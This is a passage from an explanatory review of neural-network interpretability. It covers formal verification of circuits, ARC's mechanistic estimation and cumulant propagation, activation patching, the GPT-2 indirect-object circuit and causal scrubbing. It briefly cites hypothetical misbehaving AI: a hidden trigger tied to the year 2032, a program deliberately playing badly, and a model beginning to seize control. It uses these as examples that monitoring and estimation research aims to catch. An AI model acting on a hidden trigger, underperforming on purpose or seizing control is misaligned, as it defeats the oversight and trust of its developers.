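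The difference grows quickly with depth. One of Vorobyov and Ilyushin's methods for saving memory has to use intervals for part of the calculation. This shifted the bounds by up to 5.6 for a four-layer network and by up to 792 for a six-layer one. The bounds were still valid but much looser.

An incomplete verifier returns "unknown" when its bounds are too loose to settle the question. A complete verifier splits the problem into cases. A neuron that turns negative totals into zero is either on or off, so the verifier can calculate tighter bounds for each possibility separately. But 50 undecided neurons could produce as many as 2^50 cases, or about 10^15. The problem is NP-complete for networks of such neurons, so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

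Memory is also a limit. The weights of a single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 neurons take up about 4 GB, before the verifier stores any bounds. Vorobyov and Ilyushin divided the weights between two graphics processors, which reduced peak memory by 34–39% on wide networks without changing the bounds. They also obtained a complete proof for an image classifier trained on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs.

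For the hospital, local robustness might mean that the model's answer about a dose stays the same when a patient writes "pill" instead of "tablet". A proof of this would not show that the answer is safe, because a dangerous answer could also stay the same.

### The network, a circuit or a stand-in

A proof can be about a trained network, a circuit extracted from it, or a symbolic stand-in such as a short program. A proof about a circuit or stand-in applies to the network only if someone also bounds how much the circuit or stand-in differs from the network, as Wu and colleagues did with their idealised networks for combining shuffles.

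In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) prove bounds of this kind for circuits in small image classifiers. They join the circuit and the full network into one larger network with a shared input, and a verifier checks whether the two sets of outputs can differ by more than a chosen limit for any input in a given region. Their algorithm tries removing one part of the circuit at a time and keeps each removal only if the verifier certifies the smaller circuit.

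They compared these certified circuits with ones that a similar algorithm had tested only on sampled inputs. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, only 46.5% of the circuits tested on samples stayed within the limit throughout the region. The figure was 27.6% for traffic signs, 19.2% for handwritten digits and 9.5% for images from a taxiing aircraft. All the certified circuits stayed within the limit. They were only slightly larger, averaging 19 filters instead of 16 on CIFAR-10, but finding one took about 50 minutes instead of a quarter of a second.

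Ladner and Althoff applied verification to the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights. They bounded the gap between the model's layers and their replacements, which were either sparse autoencoders or transcoders (networks trained to imitate the output of a feedforward layer). For the autoencoder at layer 1, they proved that when synonyms replace words, each number in the reconstructed list is typically off by at most 1. The bounds were larger for later layers. The verifier's overestimates don't fully explain this, because deliberate attacks found actual errors that grew in the same way.

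Retraining the autoencoder at layer 6 with verification in mind reduced the proven limit by about 90%. Yet the verifier could guarantee a place in the top 20 for only two or three of the 20 features most active on the original sentence. GPT-2 itself may be part of the reason, since its next-token prediction changed in 21% of cases when a synonym replaced a single word.

These guarantees also apply to one layer at a time. The verifier could not carry the whole region of synonyms through the model, so Ladner and Althoff built a new region at each layer from the activations of sampled sentences. To connect the layers, they would have to show that every output of one layer falls inside the region verified for the next. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the verified region was about five times too small.

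*Towards Verifiable Transformers* verifies circuits directly in a model with about 8,000 weights and a vocabulary of 32 tokens. The model has to close quotation marks and brackets with the matching type, and each task has 128 possible inputs. For both circuits, a solver proved that:

- the circuit always makes the same choice as a short reference program;
- irrelevant changes to the text never affect the choice;
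- removing any one connection changes the choice for at least one input;
- the choice stays the same if every number in the final activations changes by up to 0.01.

Running all 128 inputs would be enough to establish agreement with the reference program, but not robustness to changes in the activations, because that involves infinitely many points.

Finding exact circuits was much harder in a model the size of GPT-2. One bracket circuit was perfect on the prompts used to select it but got only 247 of 256 new prompts right. A search with more prompts raised this to 255 of 256. The only bracket circuit that passed a final test on 512 new prompts included all 144 of the model's attention heads.

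To make the proof possible, the researcher removed the model's normalisation steps, replaced attention heads with small programs, and adjusted only the weights that read out those programs' results. A three-connection circuit for closing quotation marks then passed all four checks on 1,280 listed prompts in 67 seconds. But the proof is about the rebuilt model. Before the programs were added, the model still got 1,256 of the 1,280 choices right with the two heads they would replace switched off, so it had another way of doing the task.

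A solver can also refute an explanation without changing the model. One proposed program for closing quotation marks agreed with the circuit on every example used to build it. The solver then found that they disagreed when the input was a double quotation mark between two exclamation marks.

Proofs about symbolic programs can cover text of any length. In *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)*, Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026) work with C-RASP, a simple language designed to express what transformers can compute. A C-RASP program can check brackets by counting the opening and closing ones. It rejects the text if closing brackets ever outnumber opening ones, or if the totals differ at the end. The team translated such programs into a form that existing software can check, and used it to prove properties such as whether two programs accept the same strings.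 Learning and checking took at most 300 seconds per benchmark. But the team learned the programs from example strings, not from a trained network's weights, so the proofs do not apply to any trained network.

Agarwal and colleagues start from a transformer with only one layer. They show that a network that reads one token at a time can exactly reproduce the attention calculation at a given position. They then approximate that network with a weighted automaton, a machine that moves between a finite number of states and multiplies by a weight at each step. To find the states, they make a table of the network's outputs for every possible beginning and ending of a text. If a few patterns account for nearly the whole table, a few states are enough, and the part of the table those patterns miss limits the automaton's error.

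The table is far too large for a real model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and beginnings and endings of at most two tokens each, it already has about 6 × 10^18 entries. Agarwal and colleagues have not tested the method on a real transformer.

### How hard it is to find the right circuit

Even with a fast verifier, someone has to choose which circuit to check. A model with 144 attention heads has about 2 × 10^43 possible sets of heads (2^144), and far more possible sets of neurons. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) asked whether an algorithm could avoid searching through them all. They studied multilayer perceptrons, which are networks made only of layers of neurons, like the feedforward parts of a transformer.

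For a single input, deciding whether a network contains a circuit within a given size limit that produces the same output as the whole network is NP-complete. A proposed circuit is easy to check by running it, but unless P equals NP, no algorithm can always find one in time that grows only polynomially with the network's size. The problem is still hard for shallow networks, and finding a circuit close to the smallest possible size is also hard.

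If the circuit has to match the network on every input, the problem belongs to Σ₂ᵖ, a class that theorists believe is harder still. Even checking a proposed circuit then requires showing that no input makes it fail. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why circuits can look faithful on a test set and fail elsewhere.

Some weaker questions are easy to answer. Suppose the full network gives the right output on some input and an empty one does not. If researchers remove the parts in a fixed order, the output must go from right to wrong at some step. They can find such a step by repeatedly testing the midpoint of the remaining range, which would take at most eight tests for 144 heads. This gives them a circuit that works on that input and identifies one part the circuit needs. The circuit may still contain many parts that it doesn't need. Adolfi and colleagues argue that popular automated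 methods are well suited to finding circuits of this kind.

Testing a circuit by removing one part at a time does not guarantee that it is the smallest circuit. In an example from Hadad and colleagues, a network combines the outputs of three parts with exclusive-or, which outputs 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. One part outputs b and the other two both output a, so the two copies of a cancel and the result is b. Removing just one copy of a breaks the circuit, but removing both leaves a smaller circuit that works.

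These are worst-case results. Trained networks might have structure that makes the search easier, though Adolfi and colleagues say the evidence so far suggests otherwise. *Certified Circuits* (2026), which proposes guarantees of stability, reports that replacing the examples used in a search with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* says that, to its authors' knowledge, there is no established way to obtain a unique or provably correct circuit for a real-world transformer.

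### What AI provers can change

AI systems now prove hard theorems, and some specialise in software. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) describes an agent that proved 89.2% of the verification conditions in a benchmark. These are mathematical statements that together imply that a program meets its specification. A similar system might find better bounds for a neural network than researchers have. The loose error limits in the modular addition proof are an obvious place to try.

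Some of the tools for this already exist. *TorchLean* (2026) represents neural networks inside Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. It can check certificates for bounds on a network's outputs, and it records which parts of the argument Lean has checked and which are assumed. Ladner and Althoff used AI tools to write their paper's general proofs in Lean, but the bounds for GPT-2 came from a conventional verifier.

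A better prover would still need a specification. It could prove that a model never produces a reply that meets a formal definition of dangerous advice, but it could not show that the definition matches what doctors and patients mean by the term. An AI system could draft the definition, but people would have to check the draft.

Short proofs may also not exist. Proving robustness means proving that no counterexample exists, and finding a counterexample is NP-complete. If NP and coNP are different classes, as most complexity theorists believe, then in any proof system the proofs of some true robustness claims must grow faster than polynomially with the size of the network. No prover, however capable, could find shorter ones. Nobody knows whether trained language models are among these hard cases. The largest-of-four network is not encouraging, because the noise in its weights was hard to bound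 even though the network is small.

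## Calculating behaviour from the weights without a proof

The small errors that make proofs so difficult matter much less when the goal is only a good estimate. A mechanistic estimate of a network's behaviour is deduced from its weights instead of inferred from sampled runs. Unlike a proof, it does not guarantee a limit on its error.

Most research on these estimates comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety organisation. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a model that behaves catastrophically only if three things happen at once, each with a probability of one in a million. If the model's structure shows that the three are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10^-18, and observing one in random runs would take about 10^18 runs. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million runs, and calculating them from the weights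 could take even less work.

A proof that used only the three probabilities could guarantee only that the chance of all three things happening is at most one in a million, because they might always happen together. The estimate assumes they are independent and is a trillion times lower. If they do always happen together, the estimate is too low by that factor.

### Presuming independence

According to *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), Christiano, Neyman and Xu asked in 2022 whether there is a general framework for such deductive estimates. They started from the presumption of independence, which means treating quantities as unrelated until someone gives a reason to think otherwise, and then revising the estimate.

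Number theorists reason like this about twin primes, which are primes that differ by two. Near one million, about one number in 14 is prime. If the primality of a number were independent of the primality of the number two above it, both would be prime in about one case in 190. But if the first number is an odd prime, the second is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Similar corrections for divisibility by 3, 5 and so on lower the chance of both being prime to about one in 145, close to the actual frequency.

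A mechanistic estimator may run inputs, and even choose them at random, but unlike a sampler, it may not assume that the inputs it hasn't checked resemble those it has. Michael Winer, a researcher at ARC, considers how many of the numbers below 2^30 (about a billion) have an even number of prime factors. Suppose someone checks 1,000 of them at random and finds that 520 do. A sampler would estimate 52% for the whole range. A mechanistic estimator might start by presuming that half of all numbers qualify and that each is independent of the others. The 1,000 results then change the estimate only for those 1,000 numbers, so the estimate for the whole range becomes 50.000002%.

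The presumption can be wrong. ARC holds that when it is, there is a reason, which someone could state and add to the calculation.

Researchers can apply this approach to networks that already have compact proofs. Gross and colleagues proved a lower limit on how often a network trained to output the largest of several numbers is right. In *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, Gabriel Wu (2024) set out to estimate the average probability that the network gives to the right answer.

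### The matching sampling principle

Sampling is a demanding baseline because it works equally well whether or not anyone understands the network. When the outputs of N random runs are averaged, the expected squared error is the variance of the output divided by N. If a network outputs 1 for half of its inputs and 0 for the rest, the variance is 0.25, so the error is typically about 0.05 with 100 runs and about 0.005 with 10,000.

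ARC conjectures that understanding a network's structure is always worth at least as much as sampling it. According to this matching sampling principle, every network has an explanation, not much longer than its list of weights, that lets an estimator do at least as well as sampling for the same amount of computation. In a first version:

(G(θ, π, N) − E[M(x)])² ≤ Var[M(x)] / N

Here θ stands for the weights, π for the explanation and G for the estimator. M(x) is the network's output on input x, E is the average over random inputs, and Var is the variance. The estimator may use about as much computation as N runs of the network. It must be mechanistic, since otherwise sampling would satisfy the principle.

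This version has a loophole. The explanation could consist of the answer, such as "98%", and the estimator could copy it. ARC closes the loophole by splitting the input into a part c, which picks a question, and a part x, which varies at random. The same explanation then has to serve for all the questions, and the error only has to be small on average over them:

average over c of (G(θ, π, c, N) − E[M(c, x)])² ≤ average over c of Var[M(c, x)] / N

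For a network that adds, one question might be how often it is right when the first number ends in 7. The 98% figure alone doesn't answer this, but an account of how the network carries digits might. If the question c is 100 bits long, there are about 10^30 possible questions. An explanation of limited length can't list all the answers, so it has to contain something the estimator can use to work them out.

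ARC's argument for the principle starts with a circuit that takes 100 yes-or-no inputs and gives one yes-or-no output. Suppose a simple calculation estimates that the circuit outputs "yes" for 50% of inputs, but the true figure is 49%. With 2^100 possible inputs, a gap this large can't be a coincidence. Perhaps different parts of the circuit use the same inputs, which makes their results correlated. If the explanation includes this correlation, a better calculation can use it to get 49%. Or perhaps only the first ten inputs matter, so there are only 1,024 distinct cases, and 49% of them happen to give "yes". The explanation then only has to list those ten inputs, and the estimator can run all 1,024 cases. Sampling would need about 10,000 runs to detect the gap.

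If the estimator is limited to 512 runs, it can check half of the cases and assume an even split for the rest, which is only slightly better than sampling. This is why ARC's general conjecture is only that estimators can match sampling. ARC expects much larger gains for highly structured networks, such as trained ones.

### Cumulant propagation

The most developed method, cumulant propagation, works out how the values inside a network are distributed, one layer at a time. Cumulants are numbers that summarise a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the averages, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances, which measure how widely values spread and how they vary together. Cumulants of third and higher order are all zero for a bell curve, so they measure how far a distribution departs from one.

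Wu and colleagues apply the method to networks made only of layers of neurons, with random weights and with inputs drawn from a bell curve. They want the average output of one particular network over all its inputs. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Start with the cumulants of the inputs. Each input has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and everything else is 0.
2. Multiply by the layer's weights. The cumulants of a weighted sum follow exactly from the cumulants of its terms.
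3. Apply the neurons' curve. The method replaces the curve with a series of polynomials and uses it to calculate the new cumulants, keeping only those up to a chosen order K.
4. Repeat for each layer, then read off the average of the output.

A very small network shows where the errors come from. Two neurons each receive one input and turn negative values into zero, so each has an average of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341. A neuron in the next layer takes the difference between them, which has an average of 0 and a variance of 0.682. If this difference followed a bell curve, the neuron's average output would be 0.329. The true average is 0.282, because both earlier neurons output zero a quarter of the time, which makes their difference exactly zero much more often than a bell curve allows. Including the fourth-order cumulant lowers the estimate to 0.313. The error is much smaller in a wide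 layer, since a sum of hundreds of terms is usually close to a bell curve.

Wu and colleagues proved that, on average over random weights, their best algorithm reaches a given accuracy with about n times less computation than sampling, where n is the width of the network. The theorem applies to networks with a fixed number of layers, sufficiently large widths, and polynomial activation functions instead of the usual one, and only when the target accuracy is high. At a width of 256, the algorithm would need 256 times less computation, up to a constant factor that the theorem doesn't specify.

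They then tested real networks with the usual curve, using 17 billion samples for each to establish the true averages. With 256 neurons per layer and four hidden layers, the best versions of the algorithm beat sampling across amounts of computation spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. The factor was around 1,000 with two hidden layers, but with eight, the versions that tracked fourth-order cumulants did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The current code does less well in running time because some steps that involve little arithmetic take most of the time.

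### Estimating rare events

*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Sampling is a poor way to find or measure such rare failures. If an event has a probability of one in 570,000, then 5,695 runs will almost always contain no examples, and if they do contain one, the estimate will be about 100 times too high. When the probability is below 1/N, guessing zero has a smaller typical error than estimating it from N samples.

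Wu and colleagues changed their networks so that the output was 1 when a certain value exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise. Cumulant propagation estimated probabilities near one in 570,000 with a typical error of less than 30%, using about as much computation as 5,695 runs of the network. It outperformed sampling and three other methods until the probabilities fell to about one in 57 million.

This is good evidence that a calculation can measure events that never show up in tests. But these events are the upper tail of a roughly bell-shaped distribution, a shape that cumulants describe well. A hidden rule about the year 2032 would be learned structure, which a calculation that treated the weights as random would miss.

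### Deeper networks

ARC and AIcrowd, a platform for machine-learning contests, launched a public competition in May 2026 to improve these methods. ARC acknowledged in its announcement that its methods break down as networks get deeper. The organisers counted arithmetic operations. They allowed any approach, including sampling and code written by language models, though ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic.

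Phase 1 used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, and the leading published methods relied on sampling. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a contestant's survey of the write-ups, reports that these methods either run the network on inputs spread evenly over all directions, or use a quick calculation from the weights to find neurons that are nearly always on or off and then sample the rest. The best new mechanistic entry cut the error of third-order cumulant propagation by 77%, but its error was still about eight times that of evenly spread sampling. An earlier edition, *A technique census of Phase 1*, cites measurements in which the third-order method's advantage over sampling fell from 46 times at four layers to 1.3 times at 32. The survey may have missed better mechanistic methods, since many contestants with high scores published nothing.

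These results are consistent with the theorem, which covers a fixed depth and growing width. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error depends on depth divided by width. That ratio was 1/8 in Phase 1. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* lists the Phase 2 networks as 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep, a ratio of 1/64, so cumulants should work much better on them.

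### Finding the second-largest number

In January 2026, ARC released *AlgZoo*, a collection of very small trained networks that, unlike random networks, contain learned algorithms to explain. They have between 8 and 1,408 parameters (individual weights). The largest that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters, and one with 432 is still not fully understood despite substantial effort.

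ARC has spent the most time on recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. These networks read one number at a time and update a small set of internal values after each. The smallest has two internal values and reads only two numbers, so it just has to find the position of the smaller one. ARC built a perfect version by hand, which in effect subtracts one number from the other. If it reads 5 and then 3, its internal values are 5 and 0 after the first number, then max(0, 3 − 5) = 0 and max(0, 5 − 3) = 2 after the second. It scores the first position 0 − 2 = −2 and the second 2 − 0 = 2, so it correctly picks the second.

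The trained version does almost the same, but gives the two numbers slightly different importance. The gap between its two scores is

a₀x₀ − a₁x₁

where x₀ and x₁ are the numbers it reads, and a₀ and a₁ are positive and depend on which of six regions the pair falls in. In four of these regions, the difference between a₀ and a₁ always favours the right answer. In the other two, a₀ and a₁ are equal to within about one part in 2,048, so the network can be wrong only if the two numbers are almost the same. The fraction of pairs this close is about 1/(2π × 2,048), or roughly one in 13,000, which is very near the measured error rate. ARC needed only a handful of operations to calculate this, while sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

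ARC also has a stricter test, surprise accounting. It measures in bits how unlikely the results of all the checks in the explanation were, and adds any remaining surprise about the network's accuracy. ARC counts an explanation as full understanding if the total is no greater than the number of bits of selection that training applied to the weights. For the smallest network the total is about 40 bits: 14 for the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 for comparing a₀ with a₁ in four regions, and 22 for the two being nearly equal in the other two regions. ARC thinks this plausibly matches the amount of selection, though it did not measure that amount.

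| Numbers read | Parameters | Accuracy | ARC's estimate compared with sampling | Accuracy of ARC's hand-built version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 99.99% | Much more efficient | 100% |
| 3 | 32 | 98.5% | Roughly equal | 99.99% |
| 10 | 432 | 95.3% | No competitive estimate | 99% |

Checking regions one by one stops working for larger networks because the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps. ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks for the 32-parameter network. For the 432-parameter network, it looked for meaningful internal values instead. One neuron roughly tracks the largest number before the latest one, and another tracks how much the latest number raises the maximum. Others track the largest number when one recent position is left out. These values are enough to solve the task. In the list 3, 8, 5, leaving out the first or last number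 gives a maximum of 8, but leaving out the middle one gives 5. The drop shows that the middle number is the largest and the second-largest is 5.

ARC used this idea to build a 22-neuron network that is more accurate than the trained one, but this doesn't explain the trained network, which has only 16 neurons. ARC's analysis relied on five neurons with few strong connections, while most of the other 11 have many. The analysis also ignored approximation errors, which matter more for the more complex neurons. By the usual standards of interpretability, ARC had a partial circuit and a plausible algorithm, but it could not use them to calculate why the network is right 95.3% of the time instead of 90% or 99%.

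### Attempts by outsiders

ARC challenged other researchers to match sampling on the 432-parameter network. Keane took up the challenge on the forum LessWrong and found that the network becomes 100% accurate if every input except the two largest is set to zero, and that removing almost any neuron greatly reduces its accuracy. Keane also showed that once someone knows which neurons are on at each step, the rest of the calculation is linear and easy to analyse. A mechanistic estimate would still require deducing from the weights how often each on-off pattern occurs and how often it leads to a wrong answer.

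A stronger claim appeared in the comments on *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026), an essay by ARC's executive director. A commenter posted an AI-written summary of a private tool that reportedly calculates the network's accuracy from the weights as 0.953019, exactly the figure from sampling. An estimate from even a billion random samples would typically miss the true accuracy by about 0.000007, so a match to six decimal places suggests that the tool may have used the same samples. Nobody else can check this without the code. Earlier in the same discussion, Christiano had written that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone for ARC.

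### What "mechanistic" means

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so nobody can yet prove or refute the matching sampling principle. Winer offers a working rule, which is never to assume that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. The rule also applies inside the network. If two neurons rise and fall together on 100 inputs, a mechanistic estimate can't rest on the assumption that they do so in general. ARC replies that its researchers agree well enough on particular cases for the idea to guide their work. The theorem about random networks avoids the problem because it compares error with the amount of computation, both of which are exactly defined.

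### Trained networks and real inputs

The lack of results for trained networks is a more serious objection. Wu and colleagues also used their method to train a small network to imitate a random one. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, possibly because the method's guarantees hold only for random weights. Winer writes that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial case in which an estimator must use learned structure, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

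ARC plans to start from the random network that exists before training and adjust the estimate as each training step adds structure. It has come closest to this by making substantial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, in which training changes only the last set of weights.

Real inputs are as hard to define for an estimate as for a proof. Winer accepts that researchers will have to learn the distribution of prompts from samples. Winer thinks this is safe because nothing has shaped the world's prompts to look good to testers, whereas training may have shaped the model that way. The argument is reasonable for ordinary users but weaker for attackers, who choose prompts to mislead a model.

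### Finding the explanation

Even if every network has a good explanation, finding it could be too hard. Christiano considers it very likely that good explanations exist, but gives "less than 50-50" odds that finding them is not much harder than training the network. One reason for doubt is that most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so that no efficient observer can learn anything from its code except what it outputs for each input. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, an efficient observer could learn no more from studying them than from running the network.

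ARC responds with a second version of the principle, in which an explaining algorithm follows the training run, records structure as it appears, and uses about as much computation as the training itself. This would roughly double the cost of producing a model, which ARC considers worthwhile to avoid a catastrophe. An outside auditor who had only the finished weights might then be unable to produce an explanation.

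### Explanations that only an algorithm can use

These explanations are meant to let an algorithm calculate answers, so ARC doesn't expect people to be able to read them. An explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible. ARC calls this algorithmic understanding, in contrast to the partial, human understanding that most interpretability researchers want.

In the discussion of his essay, Christiano gave the example of a chess program. An explanation of this kind would let an estimator predict how often the program beats another one from a given position, with less computation than playing the games, but it would not teach anyone chess. If the program sometimes chose to play badly, the estimator would predict a lower chance of winning in those positions, though its output would not show that the program wasn't trying. Similarly, someone could estimate the probability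 that an investigation of a model's actions would find something badly wrong, and that probability should rise if the model began to seize control.

Such probabilities might be enough to predict and prevent failures, if someone can specify the failure precisely enough to calculate its probability. But a person would not learn from them why the model behaves as it does. A developer could know that a model has a one in a billion chance of giving dangerous advice, and have a correct explanation of that figure on file, without being able to say why the model would ever give such advice.

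## Testing a claimed mechanism by changing the network

To find out why a model gives an answer, researchers often begin by checking whether its activations contain the relevant information. They train a probe, a small model, to predict that information from the activations alone. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui used probes on three families of open models as they completed rhyming couplets. By the end of the first line, the probes could predict the coming rhyme, and they did so more accurately on larger models. But when the researchers replaced activations to test whether the models used this information, they found that only Gemma-3-27B did.

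A probe can succeed even if the model doesn't use the information the probe finds. Similarly, a car's engine noise reveals roughly how fast the car is going, but muffling the noise doesn't slow the car. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues therefore warn in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that probes detect correlations rather than causes. To find out what the model uses, researchers have to change something inside it and see what happens to the output.

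### What to put in a part's place

The result of an ablation depends on what researchers put in place of the part they remove. They can use zeros, the part's average activation over many prompts, or its activation on a different prompt (resampling).

Suppose an attention head outputs 8 when a prompt contains a repeated name and 12 when it doesn't, and the two kinds of prompt are equally common. A later neuron outputs how far this number exceeds 10, so it gives 0 for prompts with a repeated name and 2 for the rest. If researchers replace the head's output with zero or with its average, 10, the neuron gives 0 for every prompt. Neither ablation changes the neuron's output on prompts with a repeated name, so both would suggest that the head doesn't matter there. Resampling puts in 8 half the time and 12 the other half, so it reveals that the head matters for both kinds of prompt.

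Zero is also an arbitrary value. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) got noisy results from zero ablation in *Interpretability in the Wild*, perhaps because later parts of a network rely on a head's average output as a constant. Resampling avoids this by using only values that the part produces on other prompts. But these values can still conflict with the network's other activations. For example, an activation that signals a repeated name can end up alongside activations from a prompt without one.

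### Activation patching

Activation patching usually means resampling from a second prompt that researchers have chosen to differ in one relevant way. For the prompt "Mary and John went out, and John gave the keys to", it works like this:

1. Run the model and record the logit difference, which is its raw score for the right answer ("Mary") minus its raw score for the wrong one ("John").
2. Run it on a second prompt in which Mary gives the keys, so that the right answer is "John", and save the activations.
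3. Run the first prompt again, but overwrite one activation with the saved one and let the later layers recompute.
4. Compare the logit differences. If "Mary" loses much of its lead, the activation carries information that the model uses to choose between the names.

The second prompt determines what the experiment tests. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out in *MIB* that replacing a name with a random one tests how the model chooses between the right name and a random name, which is a different task from completing the sentence.

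A good experiment also includes a change that should have no effect. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied how three models with three to four billion weights pick up made-up labels from examples in the prompt, such as "foo" for pleasant experiences and "bar" for bad ones. When they replaced one example sentence with a sentence of the opposite kind but kept its label, the odds of the right answer fell by a factor of about 18. They reproduced about 80% of this drop, measured on a logarithmic scale, by patching only the activations that determine how much attention each label receives in nine of the upper layers. As a control, they replaced the sentence with another of the same kind and length, which changed the odds by only about 8%. The activations therefore carry information about the kind of sentence, and little else about the sentence affects the answer.

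Comparison with random parts can also show that a result is weaker evidence than it seems. About twenty heads pass information about the kind of sentence to the label. Ablating six of them did no more damage than ablating six random heads from the same layers, so this experiment gives no reason to single out those six.

### The indirect-object circuit

The best-known circuit found by such methods is in GPT-2 Small, which has 144 attention heads. In 2022, Wang and colleagues studied how the model completes sentences like the one about Mary and John. This task is called indirect-object identification because the missing name is the indirect object of "gave". GPT-2 Small scores the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of these sentences. The average logit difference is 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1.

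The team worked backwards from the output. They invented path patching, which overwrites a head's output only along chosen routes, to separate a head's direct influence from its influence through other heads. They first found three "name mover" heads, which attend to a name and copy it, directly raising the score of the right name. Four other heads turn the name movers' attention away from the repeated name, and heads in earlier layers detect the repetition. Together, the heads find the names in the sentence, discard the repeated one, and output the other.

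The team then ablated all three name movers at once, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over their role. The team added the eight of these with the strongest direct effect to the circuit as "backup name movers", and suggested that the model had learned this redundancy because parts of it were randomly switched off during training. They also found two heads that lower the score of the right name. The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes.

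### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the activations of the heads outside it with their averages. They took the averages from sentences with three unrelated names, so that the replacements contained no information about which name was repeated. F(M) is the average logit difference of the full model, and F(C) is that of the circuit after this ablation.

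Faithfulness requires the circuit to perform about as well as the model:

|F(M) − F(C)| should be small

The gap was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference.

A faithful circuit can still leave out parts that the model uses. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits, and either one is enough to produce the answer. A claim that mentions only one of them is perfectly faithful. Completeness rules this out by requiring the circuit and the model to respond in the same way when researchers remove any set K of the circuit's parts from both:

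|F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small for every K

If K is the whole claimed circuit, removing K leaves nothing of the circuit, but the model still works because it has the second copy.

Minimality requires every part v to make a difference once some set K of other parts has been removed:

|F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)| should be large for some K

The set K matters because of redundancy. In the model with two copies, removing part of one copy has no effect until the other copy has been removed.

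Checking completeness for every possible set of heads K would take too long, so the team tested a sample. When they removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads, the circuit and the model performed similarly. But when they searched for the worst cases, they found sets that produced gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the full logit difference, so the circuit failed the hardest test of completeness. Every head passed the minimality test, though some contributed only about 1% of the logit difference.

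The team also tested a simpler circuit without the backup name movers or the two heads that lower the correct name's score. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's, so anyone comparing the two on faithfulness alone would have chosen the simpler circuit, even though it was missing more. Removing whole classes of heads easily showed that it was incomplete.

The circuit also led to a correct prediction. If the model picks the name that isn't repeated, repeating both names should cause more errors. When the team added a sentence that mentioned the right name again, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned the wrong name instead, the figure was 0.4%. The team acknowledged that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

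### What later work changed

The 26 heads are only part of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues left the feedforward layers intact when they tested the heads, and the model could no longer do the task when they ablated every feedforward layer after the first.

Units smaller than a head can also be useful. The four heads that redirect attention carry two signals, one for the repeated name and one for its position. When Mueller and colleagues treated each head as a whole, the best match assigned the position signal to three heads and the name signal to the fourth. They predicted the effects of swaps more accurately when they looked for each signal along particular directions within the heads.

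The number of heads also does not carry over to other models. In the ten versions of Pythia-160m described earlier, the number of heads needed for a similar task varied from one training run to the next.

In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also questioned the tests. They found that the published circuit gives the same answer as the full model on 99% of new prompts when they replace everything outside it with resampled activations. They then made altered circuits of the same size by swapping some of the published circuit's connections for others, and compared each with the published one. When they scored faithfulness with average activations, the circuit that matched the model's answers less well got the higher score in 33.9% of comparisons. With resampling, this fell to 4.4%. The original paper's 87% therefore depends on its choice of ablation as well as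 on the circuit.

### Swaps that a hypothesis predicts

Faithfulness tests whether a set of parts is enough to produce a behaviour, but not what each part computes. Two stricter frameworks, causal scrubbing and causal abstraction, require a hypothesis to predict what happens when activations are swapped between inputs.

Lawrence Chan and colleagues introduced causal scrubbing in 2022 to test hypotheses about how a network works. Each hypothesis has to state which information about the input matters to each part of the network. Researchers then replace each part's activation with its activation on another input that shares that information. If the hypothesis is right, these swaps should not change the model's performance.

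Suppose someone claims that certain activations carry only one fact about a sum, namely whether the ones digits produce a carry. They do in 17 + 25, and also in 36 + 59. Copying these activations from the second sum into the first should therefore leave the answer at 42, and so should copying them from any other sum with a carry. If the activations also contain the rough size of the answer, many of these swaps will change it. Parts that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant receive activations from random inputs, and researchers make all the swaps together. They can then calculate how much of the model's performance survives:

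share recovered = (random loss − loss after swaps) / (random loss − normal loss)

Here the loss measures how badly the model predicts, and the random loss is its loss when its outputs come from unrelated inputs. A score of 1 means that the swaps did not increase the loss.

A vague hypothesis can pass this test too easily. If someone claims that every detail of the input matters to every part of the network, the only permitted swap is between identical inputs. That swap changes nothing, so the hypothesis scores 1. A high score is impressive only if the hypothesis allows swaps between very different inputs.

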